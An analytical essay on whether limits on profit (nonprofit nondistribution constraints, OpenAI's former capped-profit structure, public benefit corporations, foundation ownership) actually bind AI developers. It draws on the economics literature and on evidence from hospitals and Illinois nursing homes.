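# Do Profit Caps and Nondistribution Constraints Bind AI Developers and AI Agents?

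## What a limit on profit forbids, and three tests of whether it binds

A limit on profit restricts who may take money out of an organization, and how much. An ordinary company has no such limit, so whatever remains after it pays its staff, suppliers and lenders belongs to its shareholders. A charity may not give that surplus to the people who run it. Several legal forms lie between the two, and some companies that develop artificial intelligence have tried them. The best-known case is OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Four years later OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a ceiling and the nonprofit would own everything above it. The company expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, which donations were unlikely to supply. It also wanted to put its stated mission ahead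 of returns to investors. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

A promise to limit profit is easy to keep while there is no profit to divide. The dispute is over whether the limit changes what an organization pays out and does once there is profit, and whether it lasts once somebody stands to gain a great deal by removing it. A similar question arises for AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, when their operators set them to earn money and cap the earnings. In either setting, a limit *binds* if removing it would change what the organization or agent pays out or does.

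### What a nonprofit may earn and whom it may pay

The money at issue is the surplus, which is the revenue left after the real costs of production. Real costs can be lower than the costs in the accounts, because a salary far above the market rate is recorded as a cost even though part of it is surplus.

*Reforming Nonprofit Corporation Law* (Hansmann, 1981) defines a nonprofit by its nondistribution constraint, which bars it from distributing its net earnings to the individuals who control it, such as its directors, officers or members. A nonprofit may still make as large a profit as it can, though people often assume otherwise, provided that it keeps the money and spends it on its purposes. For example, a museum can run its gift shop at a profit and use the money to pay for exhibitions.

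The constraint also lets a nonprofit pay insiders reasonable salaries for their work and, as Hansmann points out, a reasonable return on their capital, since it needs both work and capital to operate. Under a parallel US tax rule for charities, "no part of the net earnings" may benefit a private shareholder or individual. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Prohibitions on Private Inurement & Benefit by Tax-Exempt Organizations* (2026), explains that influence over the organization, more than a formal title, makes someone an insider. Besides dividends, cheap loans, excessive rent, personal use of the charity's assets and unreasonable pay can all break the rule.

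Much then depends on what "reasonable" means. The IRS, the federal tax agency, defines reasonable compensation in *Intermediate sanctions* as what a like enterprise would ordinarily pay for like services in like circumstances, counting bonuses, severance and most benefits along with salary. Suppose a public charity pays its director $3 million for work worth $2 million by that standard. The director owes a penalty tax of 25% of the $1 million excess, or $250,000, and a further tax of 200% of the excess if the director does not correct the overpayment in time. But if comparable employers pay $3 million for such work, there is no excess. The organization also owes a separate 21% tax on pay above $1 million to certain employees, which makes high salaries more expensive but does not forbid them. The nondistribution constraint therefore sets no fixed limit on what an insider may earn, and in a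 field with very high wages, as AI research now is, a nonprofit can pay very high wages and still comply.

### The arithmetic of a profit cap

A profit cap does put a figure on it. It is a ceiling on the total return that an investor may receive, with anything above the ceiling going to a nonprofit or some other stated use. If an investor puts in K, the cap is a multiple c of that sum, and the investment eventually returns R, then

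- the investor receives min(R, cK), the smaller of the return and the ceiling;
- the nonprofit receives max(R − cK, 0), whatever is left above the ceiling, or nothing.

OpenAI set the multiple at 100 for its first round of investors. With c = 100, an investment of K = $10 million has a ceiling of $1 billion, and TechCrunch used the same example when it reported the plan. The investor would keep all of a $400 million return, but only $1 billion of a $1.2 billion return, with the remaining $200 million going to the nonprofit.

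| Return on 10 invested | Cap multiple | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 | 100 | 300 |
| 400 | 100 | 400 | 0 |
| 400 | 1,000 | 400 | 0 |
| 1,200 | 10 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 1,200 | 100 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1,200 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 0 |

With a multiple of 1,000, the investor receives exactly what an uncapped shareholder would have in both cases. Decades before any AI company capped its investors' returns, Hansmann argued more generally that if a nonprofit sells a security whose ceiling is so high that earnings will never reach it, the security is in effect nonvoting common stock. He doubted that any rational investor would buy such a security, because managers who could not share in the earnings would have no reason to produce any. OpenAI's design partly met that objection, since its employees also held capped stakes.

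Even a cap that the company will probably never reach can take most of an investment's expected value from the investor, if that value lies in a few enormous outcomes. Suppose the same investment of 10 has a 1% chance of returning 1,200 and otherwise returns nothing. Its expected return is 12, with 10 going to the investor and 2 to the nonprofit. If it instead has a 0.1% chance of returning 12,000, the expected return is still 12, but the investor's share falls to 1 and the nonprofit's rises to 11. OpenAI said in 2019 that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe to investors and staff. Given that forecast, a cap of 100 times was a serious concession, though it would have been close to no limit under a more ordinary one.

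Under the formula, the investor keeps every extra dollar until returns reach the ceiling, as in an ordinary company, and has no interest in further profit after that. A cap should therefore affect behavior through the investor's own interest only when returns are near the ceiling or people expect them to get there.

### A public purpose without a ceiling

Several AI developers are public benefit corporations. In Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, the code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines such a corporation as a for-profit company that names one or more public benefits in its charter. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. These provisions do not restrict profits or dividends. Directors owe no duty to the people the benefit is meant for, and those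 people cannot sue to enforce it.

According to a recent ruling, the form does change what directors owe shareholders. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, needed cash quickly in early 2025. Two investment funds that had already lent to it offered more, on terms that let them swap their existing loans for stock at $2.25 a share. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. The swap would raise the funds' combined holding from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other shareholders sued. Judge Cook dismissed the suit in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026). Courts have often expected directors of an ordinary Delaware company to seek the best price reasonably available for shareholders when control changes hands. Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty, and that the statute protects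 a decision that is informed, disinterested and not beyond the bounds of sound judgment.

So directors of these companies have more freedom to put other interests ahead of the share price. They need not give up profit for the public's benefit, and investors may gain from their discretion, as the two funds stood to do here.

### Payout, conduct and durability

Whether a limit on profit binds is several questions, and people often cite evidence on one as if it answered another. This section uses three tests to separate them.

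An organization passes the payout test if insiders, meaning the people who control it or invest in it, receive less money than they would without the limit on profit. A nonprofit does not pass just because it has never paid a dividend. Its founders may never have wanted one, or they may draw the same money as salary. Nobody can directly observe what insiders would have received without the limit.

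Under the conduct test, a limit on profit binds if the organization acts differently, whether by charging less, spending more on quality or safety, serving customers who bring in little revenue, or holding back a product that would sell. The change may not be an improvement. Hansmann expected managers with no claim on the earnings to cut prices and raise quality, but also to let costs rise and to pursue prestige and size. An AI laboratory that put its whole surplus into a larger model would keep that money from insiders, but this might not reassure people who worry about the pace of AI development.

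A limit on profit is durable if it lasts even when keeping it has drawbacks, such as losing an investor or growing more slowly than a rival. A limit that nobody has yet had reason to remove has not passed this test. A cap set far above any likely return, for example, could stand for decades without showing that it is durable.

The British community interest company (CIC), a form of limited company for businesses with a social purpose, shows how a limit can do well on one test and badly on another. According to the CIC Regulator's *Changes to the Dividend and Interest Caps for Community Interest Companies* (2013), CICs that paid dividends to private shareholders faced two ceilings. Total dividends could not exceed 35% of distributable profits, and the dividend on each share could not exceed a set percentage of what the shareholder had originally paid for it, 20% from 2010. For a company with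 £1,000 of paid-up shares and £10,000 of distributable profit, the first ceiling allowed £3,500 in dividends and the second only £200. The per-share ceiling therefore passed the payout test, at least for successful companies with little share capital.

In *New dividend and performance related interest caps now in place* (2014), the CIC Regulator announced the end of the per-share ceiling, which had discouraged investors and kept shareholders from sharing in a company's success. The shareholders in our example could now receive £3,500. According to the regulator's current *Community Interest Companies Guidance*, the 35% ceiling is still in force, and so is the rule that a community interest company can never become an ordinary company.

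The case for lifting the per-share ceiling was weaker than the announcement suggests. The regulator had already loosened it in 2010 to attract investment, and reported three years later that no more companies had taken up the share-based form. That result fits her conclusion that the ceiling was still too tight, but it fits equally well with the ceiling never having been the main obstacle. A limit can be removed because people believe it deters investment, whether or not they have good evidence that it does.

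### Holding control is a different thing from limiting profit

In an ordinary company, a share carries both a claim on profits and a vote. A nonprofit cannot issue such shares, so, as Hansmann notes, it needs another way to decide who is in charge. Members may elect the board, an outside body may appoint it, or the board may choose its own successors. Keeping profits from insiders and giving control to a special group can easily be done separately, though they look like one arrangement because charities do both.

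Denmark has the clearest examples. In *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, Hansmann and Thomsen (2018) studied companies such as Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, in which a nonprofit foundation holds a controlling share. The foundation's directors generally choose their own successors and receive a fee that does not vary with the company's results. The company itself is a conventional business corporation, free to earn what it can and to pay dividends to its other shareholders. Earlier studies found that these firms are, on average, roughly as profitable as comparable investor-owned ones. Among the 110 firms that Hansmann and Thomsen examined, performance was better where the foundation's governance put its directors in a position closer to that of owners. This association does not prove cause, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people without a personal stake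 will hold a company back from profit.

By contrast, private shareholders in a community interest company may control the company even though the law caps their dividends, because such companies otherwise operate like any limited company.

OpenAI's 2019 plan capped investors' returns, with the excess going to the nonprofit, and separately gave the nonprofit's board control of the company. Only a minority of board members could hold financial stakes at one time, and those members could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including decisions on payouts. The company was recapitalized in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, but all shareholders now own ordinary stock with no ceiling on its value. Critics at Not For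 Private Gain (2026) agree that the restructuring removed the cap, but they think the nonprofit kept total control only over safety and security decisions.

Even if the Foundation's directors have "no financial stake", the Foundation itself gains when profits grow. It held 26% of the company when the recapitalization closed, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. The Danish foundations are in a similar position. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect directors of that company, has trustees with no financial stake. Control by people with no financial stake may well change how an organization behaves, and is worth testing for that reason, but it does not limit what investors receive.

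### Four views of what limits do

People who have studied limits on profit hold roughly four views of them. The first is that limits make a producer's promises believable. When buyers or donors cannot judge what they are getting, a problem economists call contract failure, they have more reason to trust a producer that cannot pocket the savings from cheating them. The second is that insiders take the surplus anyway, through high pay or contracts with firms they own. The third is that limits work only until they become expensive, when the people they restrain find a way to lift them. The fourth is that competition and the need for capital matter more than limits, so developers with and without them behave much alike.

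## The case that limits on profit make promises believable

Hansmann set out the standard version of the first view in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, a 1980 article on why anyone would buy from, or give to, an organization that has no owners. He began with the usual economic case for profit-seeking firms, which is that they serve customers well when customers can compare sellers' offers, agree clearly on a product and a price, and find out afterwards whether they got what they paid for. When customers cannot do these things, a seller can charge the full price and deliver less than it promised.

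A for-profit seller in that position gains by skimping, because its owners keep whatever it saves on quality. The managers of a nonprofit can skimp too, but they have less reason to, because they may not keep the savings for themselves. A buyer who knows this has some grounds for trusting them. Hansmann saw the nondistribution constraint as a second, broader contract that supplements the one the buyer cannot enforce. He accepted that organizations without owners would probably be less efficient, and thought nonprofits had an advantage only where the extra trust outweighed the lost efficiency.

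Distant aid is the simplest of Hansmann's cases. A person who gives money to the relief charity CARE is in effect buying food for strangers, and will probably never learn whether it reached them. A nursing home patient receives the service but may be too frail to judge it, complain or move elsewhere, and an insurer often pays the bill. Parents who pay for college are buying what Hansmann called a "complex and subtle service", which their child may not be able to judge reliably.

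Parts of Hansmann's argument now look dated. He thought nonprofits had no opening in medicines because each purchase was small and switching was easy, even though buyers cannot easily judge a drug. Hwang and Lund, in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025), point to several successful drug makers that are nonprofits or belong to foundations. They also note that parents and patients can now learn a good deal from rankings, guidebooks and accreditation agencies. They doubt that people choosing a hospital care much about its legal form, compared with how near it is, which doctors work there and whether it takes their insurance. If they are right, a nonprofit hospital may still deserve more trust, but patients do not choose it for that reason.

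Hansmann grouped donors and customers as "patrons" because both hand over money and expect something for it. Ellman (1982), who had helped draft California's nonprofit code, thought this was a serious mistake. In *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, he kept contract failure as part of the explanation for organizations that serve donors. But he thought clubs, trade associations and other nonprofits that serve their own customers solve a different problem and need a different legal structure. Hwang and Lund describe his alternative as customer control, in which members need a say in running the organization to be sure of its quality, and they find little evidence for it.

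Ellman's distinction is useful, though the nursing home fits it awkwardly. The relative or insurer who pays for a patient's care is a customer, but may know almost as little about what the patient receives as a donor to CARE knows about a food shipment. It probably matters more whether the payer sees the result.

### A model of the founder's choice

*Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) turned Hansmann's argument into a small model that shows how much a limit on profit has to cost the founder before it helps the buyer.

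A founder first decides whether the firm will be for-profit or nonprofit. The firm then sells one unit of its product and collects the price P before the founder chooses the quality, q, which no court can verify. Producing quality q costs c(q), so the surplus is P − c(q). In a for-profit firm, the founder takes the surplus as income. In a nonprofit, the founder has to spend it on perquisites, such as better offices, longer vacations or an easier workload, and a dollar of perquisites is worth only a fraction d of a dollar in cash. In both kinds of firm, the founder also suffers a personal loss of b for each unit by which quality falls short of a standard q*, which one can think of as the promised quality. That loss may come from a damaged reputation or from conscience.

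The founder therefore maximizes

- P − c(q) − b(q* − q) in a for-profit, which gives c′(q) = b;
- d[P − c(q)] − b(q* − q) in a nonprofit, which gives d·c′(q) = b.

Glaeser and Shleifer leave the cost function general. If c(q) = q²/2, the marginal cost of quality is q, so the for-profit founder picks q = b and the nonprofit founder picks q = b/d. With b = 2 and d = 0.5, the for-profit delivers quality 2 and the nonprofit delivers 4. The nonprofit founder chooses higher quality because money saved by lowering it could only be spent on perquisites, which are worth half as much to the founder as cash.

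The nonprofit's advantage in quality depends entirely on d. At d = 0.8 its quality is 2.5, at d = 0.95 it is about 2.1, and at d = 1 it is 2, the same as the for-profit's. So if insiders can turn the surplus into something worth nearly as much to them as cash, the limit on profit has almost no effect on quality. A high but lawful salary would do this, as would a larger computing budget for a research director who would have spent the cash on computing anyway.

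In these terms, a profit cap leaves d at 1 until returns reach the ceiling, so until then it does nothing to discourage skimping.

The model also shows when a selfish founder would accept the constraint. Buyers cannot verify quality, but they can predict what each kind of founder will do, so they pay P = z − m(q* − q), where z is what they would pay for the full promised quality and m is how much they deduct for each unit of quality they expect to lose. The table below compares a modest market (z = 22) with a richer one (z = 32), keeping b = 2 and d = 0.5 and setting q* = 5 and m = 4. These numbers are illustrative.

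| | For-profit, z = 22 | Nonprofit, z = 22 | For-profit, z = 32 | Nonprofit, z = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Price | 10 | 18 | 20 | 28 |
| Cost of production | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Surplus | 8 | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| What the surplus is worth to the founder | 8 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Founder's cost of falling short | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Founder's net gain | 2 | 3 | 12 | 8 |

In the modest market, the founder does slightly better as a nonprofit because buyers pay 8 more for a product they can trust. In the richer market, the founder does better as a for-profit. Buyers there pay 10 more than in the modest market under either legal form, but a for-profit founder gets the full benefit of that increase and a nonprofit founder gets only half.

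Glaeser and Shleifer derive both patterns in general. Nonprofit status becomes more attractive as buyers care more about hidden quality, and less attractive as the business becomes more profitable. (Their printed proposition on the first point reverses the direction, but the proof in their appendix agrees with the arithmetic here.) They conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. On this account, a limit on profit could be a sensible bargain for the founders of a small laboratory but a bad one for them once they have a product that sells.

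By the time a nonprofit converts to a for-profit firm, its founders may already have taken money from people who relied on the promise. Glaeser and Shleifer note that nonprofit status works as a commitment only if the founder cannot collect the revenue, convert the firm and keep the profits. They thought American law made the commitment fairly credible, though they knew of hospitals that had converted and of some abuses.

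They then added donors who give general funds without a contract, and assumed that each additional perquisite is worth less to the founder than the one before. A gift to a for-profit doesn't change its quality, because the founder has as much reason as before to cut quality to save money. A gift to a nonprofit raises quality, because its founder gets more perquisites and so values additional ones less. Donors would therefore favor nonprofits even without a tax deduction. But they have less reason to give when a nonprofit already has money, and in the model donations fall by a dollar for every dollar the organization earns elsewhere.

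These claims are hard to test because quality that a buyer cannot verify is often quality that a researcher cannot measure. Glaeser and Shleifer use this to explain why some comparisons of for-profit and nonprofit hospitals found no difference. They may be right, but the same explanation would excuse any failure to find a difference. They also cite a more telling observation by the economist Burton Weisbrod, that for-profit nursing homes used more sedatives than nonprofit ones. Sedatives are a cheap way to keep patients calm, and a visiting relative might not notice. This is the sort of skimping Hansmann had in mind, though it is one practice in one industry.

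### Whether nonprofit managers would skimp anyway

*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (*American Business Law Journal*, 2026) rejects Hansmann's basic reasoning, which compares what a nonprofit manager gains by cheating with what a for-profit manager gains. The article calls this the wrong comparison, because each manager will do whatever is best for himself or herself, and managers want leisure as well as income. Providing poor quality takes less effort as well as less money, so a nonprofit manager who cannot keep the savings still gains leisure by cheating, and the article concludes that both kinds of manager will cheat.

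Glaeser and Shleifer's model lets the founder take the surplus as an easier workload, but it leaves out the effort that quality requires. Suppose each unit of quality requires an extra e of effort from the founder. The for-profit founder then picks q = b − e and the nonprofit founder picks q = (b − e)/d. With b = 2, d = 0.5 and e = 1, quality falls from 2 to 1 in the for-profit and from 4 to 2 in the nonprofit. Both skimp, as the article argues, but the nonprofit still provides higher quality. If e rises to 2, both supply the lowest quality possible and the nonprofit loses its advantage. So the objection succeeds completely only where managers value the effort saved at least as much as the reputation and self-respect they lose. That could easily be true of a tired nursing home administrator. It seems less likely of people who founded a laboratory because they were worried about its product,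 although they will not always run it.

The article's second argument is that buyers who cannot judge quality can still see what other sellers charge, so no seller can charge more than the going rate. That rate falls until every seller, nonprofit or not, offers only the lowest quality. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, by contrast, buyers pay nonprofits more because they understand the founder's incentives. The two accounts differ over whether buyers give any weight to the nonprofit label, and Hwang and Lund's doubts about hospital patients support the article's view.

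Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that nonprofit status could signal that a founder cares about quality, because such a founder minds less about giving up cash. But the article argues that nonprofit status costs even less to an untrustworthy, inefficient provider who would have made little profit anyway. One of Glaeser and Shleifer's own results supports this. When producers differ in their costs, those with lower costs choose to be for-profits and those with higher costs choose to be nonprofits. A buyer who sees only the legal form therefore cannot tell a conscientious founder from one who had little profit to give up. By the same reasoning, a limit on profit is better evidence of good intentions when the founder who accepts it already has a profitable business.

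The article acknowledges that nonprofits give away part of their resources and that this makes some of their dealings trustworthy, but it argues that consumers usually cannot tell which dealings those are. It argues that nonprofits exist mainly because people want to supply charitable services, and that buyers' need for reassurance has little to do with it.

*The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms* (Glaeser, 2002) found that hospitals, museums, universities and the church were all partly captured by their elite workers. They still performed their basic missions reasonably well, which Glaeser attributed to competition. If he is right, nonprofits can keep their promises even when insiders enjoy much of the surplus, but the reason may be competition rather than the limit on profit.

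### Purpose in place of owners

Hwang and Lund accept contract failure as a partial explanation, but they are more interested in businesses it cannot explain. A foundation owns 99.9% of Mahle, a German maker of car parts, and various nonprofits control IKEA, Hershey and Carlsberg. Customers can compare furniture, chocolate and beer for themselves, so contract failure does not apply. Hwang and Lund ask how such businesses do well without shareholders who can discipline lazy or self-serving managers. They suggest that an organization's purpose can provide much of that discipline.

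Putting purpose before profit gives managers direction. In an ordinary company, any larger purpose has to serve profit. A nonprofit reverses that order, which can settle a hard choice. Patagonia, a clothing company now owned by a purpose trust and a nonprofit, has expanded its repair service and its sales of used clothes, although its chief executive expects this to reduce sales of new ones.

People may also work harder, and for less pay, when they believe in the organization's purpose. Bonuses and stock awards can weaken this motivation. The limit on profit makes the purpose credible to staff, who know that their extra effort cannot end up as somebody's dividend. This is close to Hansmann's argument, with the employee in place of the buyer. The employee gives something up in advance and cannot easily check what the organization does with it.

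Finally, staff who believe in the mission may defend it. Hwang and Lund's main example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. About 730 of 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and the board took him back. Hwang and Lund read this as employees protecting the mission from a misguided board. But OpenAI's employees could also hold stakes in the company, so they may have signed to protect their money, the mission, or both. Hwang and Lund contrast OpenAI with Amazon, where more than 450 employees asked the company to stop selling facial recognition software to the police and the company refused. But those employees were a tiny fraction of Amazon's workforce, while nearly everyone at OpenAI signed.

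The broader evidence concerns purpose more than limits on profit. Hwang and Lund cite a study by Gartenberg, Prat and Serafeim, covering nearly 500,000 people at 429 firms, in which firms with a clear sense of purpose had better accounting results and stock returns. These firms have shareholders, so the study doesn't show what a nondistribution constraint would add. The correlation may also arise because successful firms find it easier to persuade their staff that the work has a point.

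### Foundation-owned companies

Companies controlled by foundations offer a larger test, at least of whether a business can do without controlling owners who profit personally. According to figures that Hwang and Lund cite, Denmark has about 1,400 such foundations, whose companies account for 5–10% of the country's economic activity and more than 70% of its stock market's value.

These foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as investor-owned ones, which is impressive because the standard view of corporate governance implies they should do badly. But this is weak evidence that limits on profit make promises believable. Hansmann and Thomsen concluded that reassuring customers had little to do with why founders put the companies under foundations, because their products are not especially hard to judge. Founders wanted to secure control of the company after their deaths, and under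 Danish law the gift of stock also avoided inheritance, wealth and capital gains taxes.

The foundations also do not limit what other investors earn. Those investors own most of Novo Nordisk's shares, and the foundation keeps control through extra votes. Hwang and Lund's category of nonprofit enterprise includes such companies, along with Anthropic, whose investors also face no cap. Hwang and Lund treat OpenAI's investors as still capped, although the recapitalization had removed the cap.

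Nonprofit hospitals seem to close less often than for-profit ones. Hwang and Lund cite a study of American hospitals by Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, in which about 0.9% of for-profit hospitals closed each year, compared with roughly 0.2% of nonprofits. However, a hospital that stays open has not necessarily kept its promises, since donations and tax exemptions can also keep a poor one open through bad years.

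Foundation-owned companies also present a selection problem. A founder can leave a company to a foundation only if the company has survived until then, so most of these companies were already successful before the foundation took over. Comparing them with other companies in the same industry does not fully correct for this.

Hansmann and Thomsen describe a more informative case, in which no founder of a thriving business chose the structure. Savings associations became stock corporations owned by foundations, and of the seventeen that converted after 1988, only six survived to 2009. That period ended terribly for banks, and the figure isn't compared with a matched group of ordinary banks, so the structure may not be the reason so few survived. Still, the case is a reason not to expect every company that adopts the structure to match the Danish results.

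### Who cannot check, when the product is advanced AI

Contract failure justifies a limit on an AI developer's profit only if someone who deals with the developer cannot check what it delivers, and pays more, gives more or works for less because of the limit. Users, donors, staff and the wider public are in quite different positions.

Users can judge much of an AI product's quality for themselves. A programmer finds out fairly soon whether the code runs, and a dissatisfied subscriber can try a rival next month. Glaeser and Shleifer reason similarly that there are nonprofit hospitals but not nonprofit doctors because patients can more easily switch doctors or get a second opinion. Other aspects of quality are harder for users to see, such as what a company does with their conversations, or whether an assistant's advice favors a business partner. Contract failure is real in these cases, but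 certification might address it more cheaply than a limit on developers' profits. The diamond trade relies on the Gemological Institute of America to certify its stones, and Glaeser and Shleifer point out that the institute is a nonprofit. On that model, the limit on profit should apply to the AI industry's inspectors rather than its developers.

The theory fits donors best. Someone who gave money to OpenAI in 2016 was paying for research that would benefit people in general, and could neither check the benefit nor get the money back. Ellman and Hansmann would agree about this case. But a laboratory loses little by disappointing its donors once investors and customers supply nearly all of its money, as one would expect from Glaeser and Shleifer's result on donations.

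Early staff were in some ways donors too. Hwang and Lund report that OpenAI drew people away from better-paying jobs at Google and Facebook partly because of its mission. Employees who accept less money to support a mission lose what they gave if the organization later becomes an ordinary company. But staff know far more than outsiders about what a laboratory is doing, and researchers whose skills are in demand can leave, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. Employees who own shares also gain when a limit on profit is removed, so they may not object.

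The public is the hardest case, and the one that matters most to many people who worry about advanced AI. Most of the people whom a dangerous system might harm have no contract with its developer and pay it nothing, so they cannot offer a higher price for more care. In the model, let q be the care a developer takes to protect outsiders, and suppose that buyers put no value on it, so that m = 0. With the earlier figures for the modest market, the for-profit founder's net gain is 14 and the nonprofit founder's is 5. The limit still changes conduct, because the nonprofit founder takes twice as much care. But nobody rewards the founder for accepting the limit, and a founder who wanted to take more care could do so without it.

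A government could provide the missing reward by favoring developers that accept limits. Glaeser and Shleifer expected governments that are bad at monitoring contracts to deal mainly with nonprofits. Without that reward, the best reason for a founder to accept a limit for the public's sake is to bind successors, much as the Danish founders did. Customers would not leave if those successors later removed the limit, so its survival depends on the law and on whoever can enforce it.

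## The case that the surplus leaves by other routes

Hansmann's argument works only if the people who control a nonprofit cannot get the surplus in some other form. The second view of profit limits holds that these people usually can, so a ban on dividends mostly changes what the payments are called.

Suppose a nonprofit nursing home takes in $10 million a year and has real costs of $9 million. Its managers may not pay themselves the remaining $1 million as a dividend, but they have other ways to get at it:

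- They raise their own salaries by $400,000 more than the work is worth. The accounts then show a surplus of only $600,000.
- They form a company to manage the home, and the home pays it $900,000 a year for services that cost $500,000 to provide. The company makes a profit of $400,000, which it can distribute to them freely.
- They have the home sell its building, worth $5 million, to another company of theirs for $3 million. This moves $2 million at once. If depreciation had already reduced the building's recorded value to $3 million, the accounts show no loss.

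The two companies in this example are related parties, meaning they share owners or controllers with the organization that deals with them. Economists call it tunneling when insiders use distorted prices to move profit or assets to a related party. A charity that does this may be breaking the law, but someone outside it first has to notice that the price is wrong.

### Pay, and the boards that approve it

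High pay is the simplest of these routes and the hardest to identify, since a hospital or laboratory has to pay its managers something. *Nonprofit hospital CEO, employee pay gap widens*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that chief executives at 1,424 American nonprofit hospitals earned about 10.2 times the average hospital wage in 2009 and 12 times in 2023. The wider gap could be surplus leaving as pay, or it could be the going rate for running a larger and more complicated organization.

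High pay would be stronger evidence that surplus leaves through compensation if pay were higher where executives have more influence over the people who set it. *Non-Profit Hospital Governance, Conduct, and CEO Pay* (Kessler and Wygal, 2024) tests for this pattern among 1,744 nonprofit hospitals between 2018 and 2022, comparing those whose chief executive sat on the board with others in the same county and adjusting for other differences between them. Hospitals with the chief executive on the board had higher executive pay, higher operating margins and higher prices for commercially insured patients. They also tended to serve fewer low-income patients and provide better care, though both associations were weaker.

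Kessler and Wygal think the harm from self-interested management probably outweighs the gain in quality, but they warn that the associations may not be causal. A chief executive who runs a hospital well might earn both a raise and a seat on the board. The higher margins also don't fit the simplest explanation, that surplus leaks out as excessive pay, because such pay is recorded as a cost and would lower the margin. They fit better with the explanation that executives make the hospital more profitable and get a share of the gain.

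Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios (2025), in *Control Without Ownership*, found that the pay of nonprofit hospital chief executives rises with the hospital's profits but is unrelated to quality of care or charity care. Rice University's *Nonprofit hospital CEOs rewarded more for size, profits than quality of care* describes a similar result for more than 1,800 hospitals and health systems. This weakens Hansmann's argument, because a chief executive whose salary follows profit can gain by skimping on quality. However, Lewellen and colleagues also found that pay responds less to performance in nonprofits than in for-profits, so the nondistribution constraint seems to weaken the incentive without removing it.

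Nonprofit boards look poorly equipped to resist. In the same study, the average board of a nonprofit hospital system had 19.8 directors, compared with 9.0 at for-profit systems of similar size. The nonprofits' independent directors had less experience in health care or finance, and typically had no pay or stake, while the median independent director of a for-profit system earned $270,000 a year and held $594,000 of its stock. Nonprofit hospitals with poor finances were also only half as likely as for-profit ones to be taken over, so their managers had less to fear from wasting money.

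None of this proves that weak boards cause high pay. A large board may be useful for raising donations, and directors who own stock have their own reasons to favor profit over patients. The closest evidence Lewellen and colleagues cite is an older study by Brickley, Van Horn and Wedig of 308 nonprofit hospitals, in which chief executives earned more where insiders sat on the board.

### Nursing homes that pay their owners' companies

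The best measurements of tunneling come from nursing homes in Illinois, which has required them to report their dealings with related parties since 2000. *Tunneling and Hidden Profits in Health Care* (Gandhi and Olenski 2024, revised September 2025) uses these reports to estimate how much profit the homes' owners took out through other companies. In 99% of the dealings, the home and its supplier had all the same owners.

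Payments to related parties grew from about 5.5% of the homes' spending in 2000 to 12% in 2021. Rent and management fees made up 77% of these payments but less than a fifth of the homes' total spending. Homes rarely bought nursing from a related party. This pattern is suspicious because an auditor can check nursing more easily than management services, but it doesn't show how much of the money was profit.

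Gandhi and Olenski followed each home from four years before it began paying a related party to four years after, and compared the change in its costs with the change over the same years at homes that had not made the switch. Simply comparing homes that use related parties with homes that do not would be misleading, because homes that use them are larger and more often in Chicago, where land may cost more. For real estate, they looked only at homes that had owned their property and then sold it to a related party and rented it back. Such a home stays in the same building under the same ultimate owner, so its real costs should hardly change.

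Its reported costs moved a great deal.

| Per bed, per year | Real estate | Management |
|---|---|---|
| Homes that began paying a related party | 83 | 79 |
| Fall in the home's direct spending | $2,561 | $1,283 |
| New payments to the related party | $4,328 | $2,742 |
| Net rise in reported cost | $1,744 | $1,124 in the first year |

(The rows do not subtract exactly because the study trimmed extreme values from each series separately.) Real estate costs rose by 42.4%. Management costs rose by an average of $1,435, or about a quarter, and kept rising slightly after the first year.

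The sale of the building moved still more value. After a typical sale, the home's recorded assets fell by $60,621 per bed but its debts fell by only $27,794. The most plausible reason for the $32,827 difference is that the related party paid too little for the property. Recorded values also leave out decades of rising land prices. Gandhi and Olenski estimate that the sale moved $54,396 per bed once those are included.

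To estimate hidden profit across the industry, they wrote a home's reported cost as

- reported cost = true cost + (1 − θ)p,

where p is what the home pays the related party and θ is the share of that payment that covers real costs. The hidden profit is therefore (1 − θ)p. They estimated 1 − θ at 36.1% for real estate and 41.7% for management, so a home that paid a sister company $500,000 in rent was hiding about $180,000. For therapy the figure was only 2.2%, and statistically no different from zero. The federal government can check therapy against claims and patient records, which may be why owners do not inflate its price.

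In 2019 the average Illinois nursing home reported a profit of $137,632. Including hidden profits, it made $428,398, so 68% of profits were hidden. This helps explain why investors were paying around $100,000 per bed for homes that seemed to earn almost nothing. At that price, reported profits alone imply an annual return of 4.83%. Adding the hidden profits and the assets moved out through cheap sales raises the return to 13.11%. If the homes had spent their hidden profits on registered nurses, average nursing time would have risen from 0.69 to 0.93 hours per resident each day.

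The 68% estimate is uncertain because the margins behind it have wide ranges of error, from 16% to 56% for real estate and from 12% to 72% for management. It also assumes that homes that had used related parties since before 2000 charged themselves markups similar to those of homes that switched later. The estimates would be too high if the new landlords and managers were providing more than before. That is hard to believe for real estate, because a building would have had to become 42% more valuable to its occupants in the year its owner sold it to a related party. Gandhi and Olenski also found no meaningful change in staffing, beds or patients' health after the switch, although some of their health measures were imprecise.

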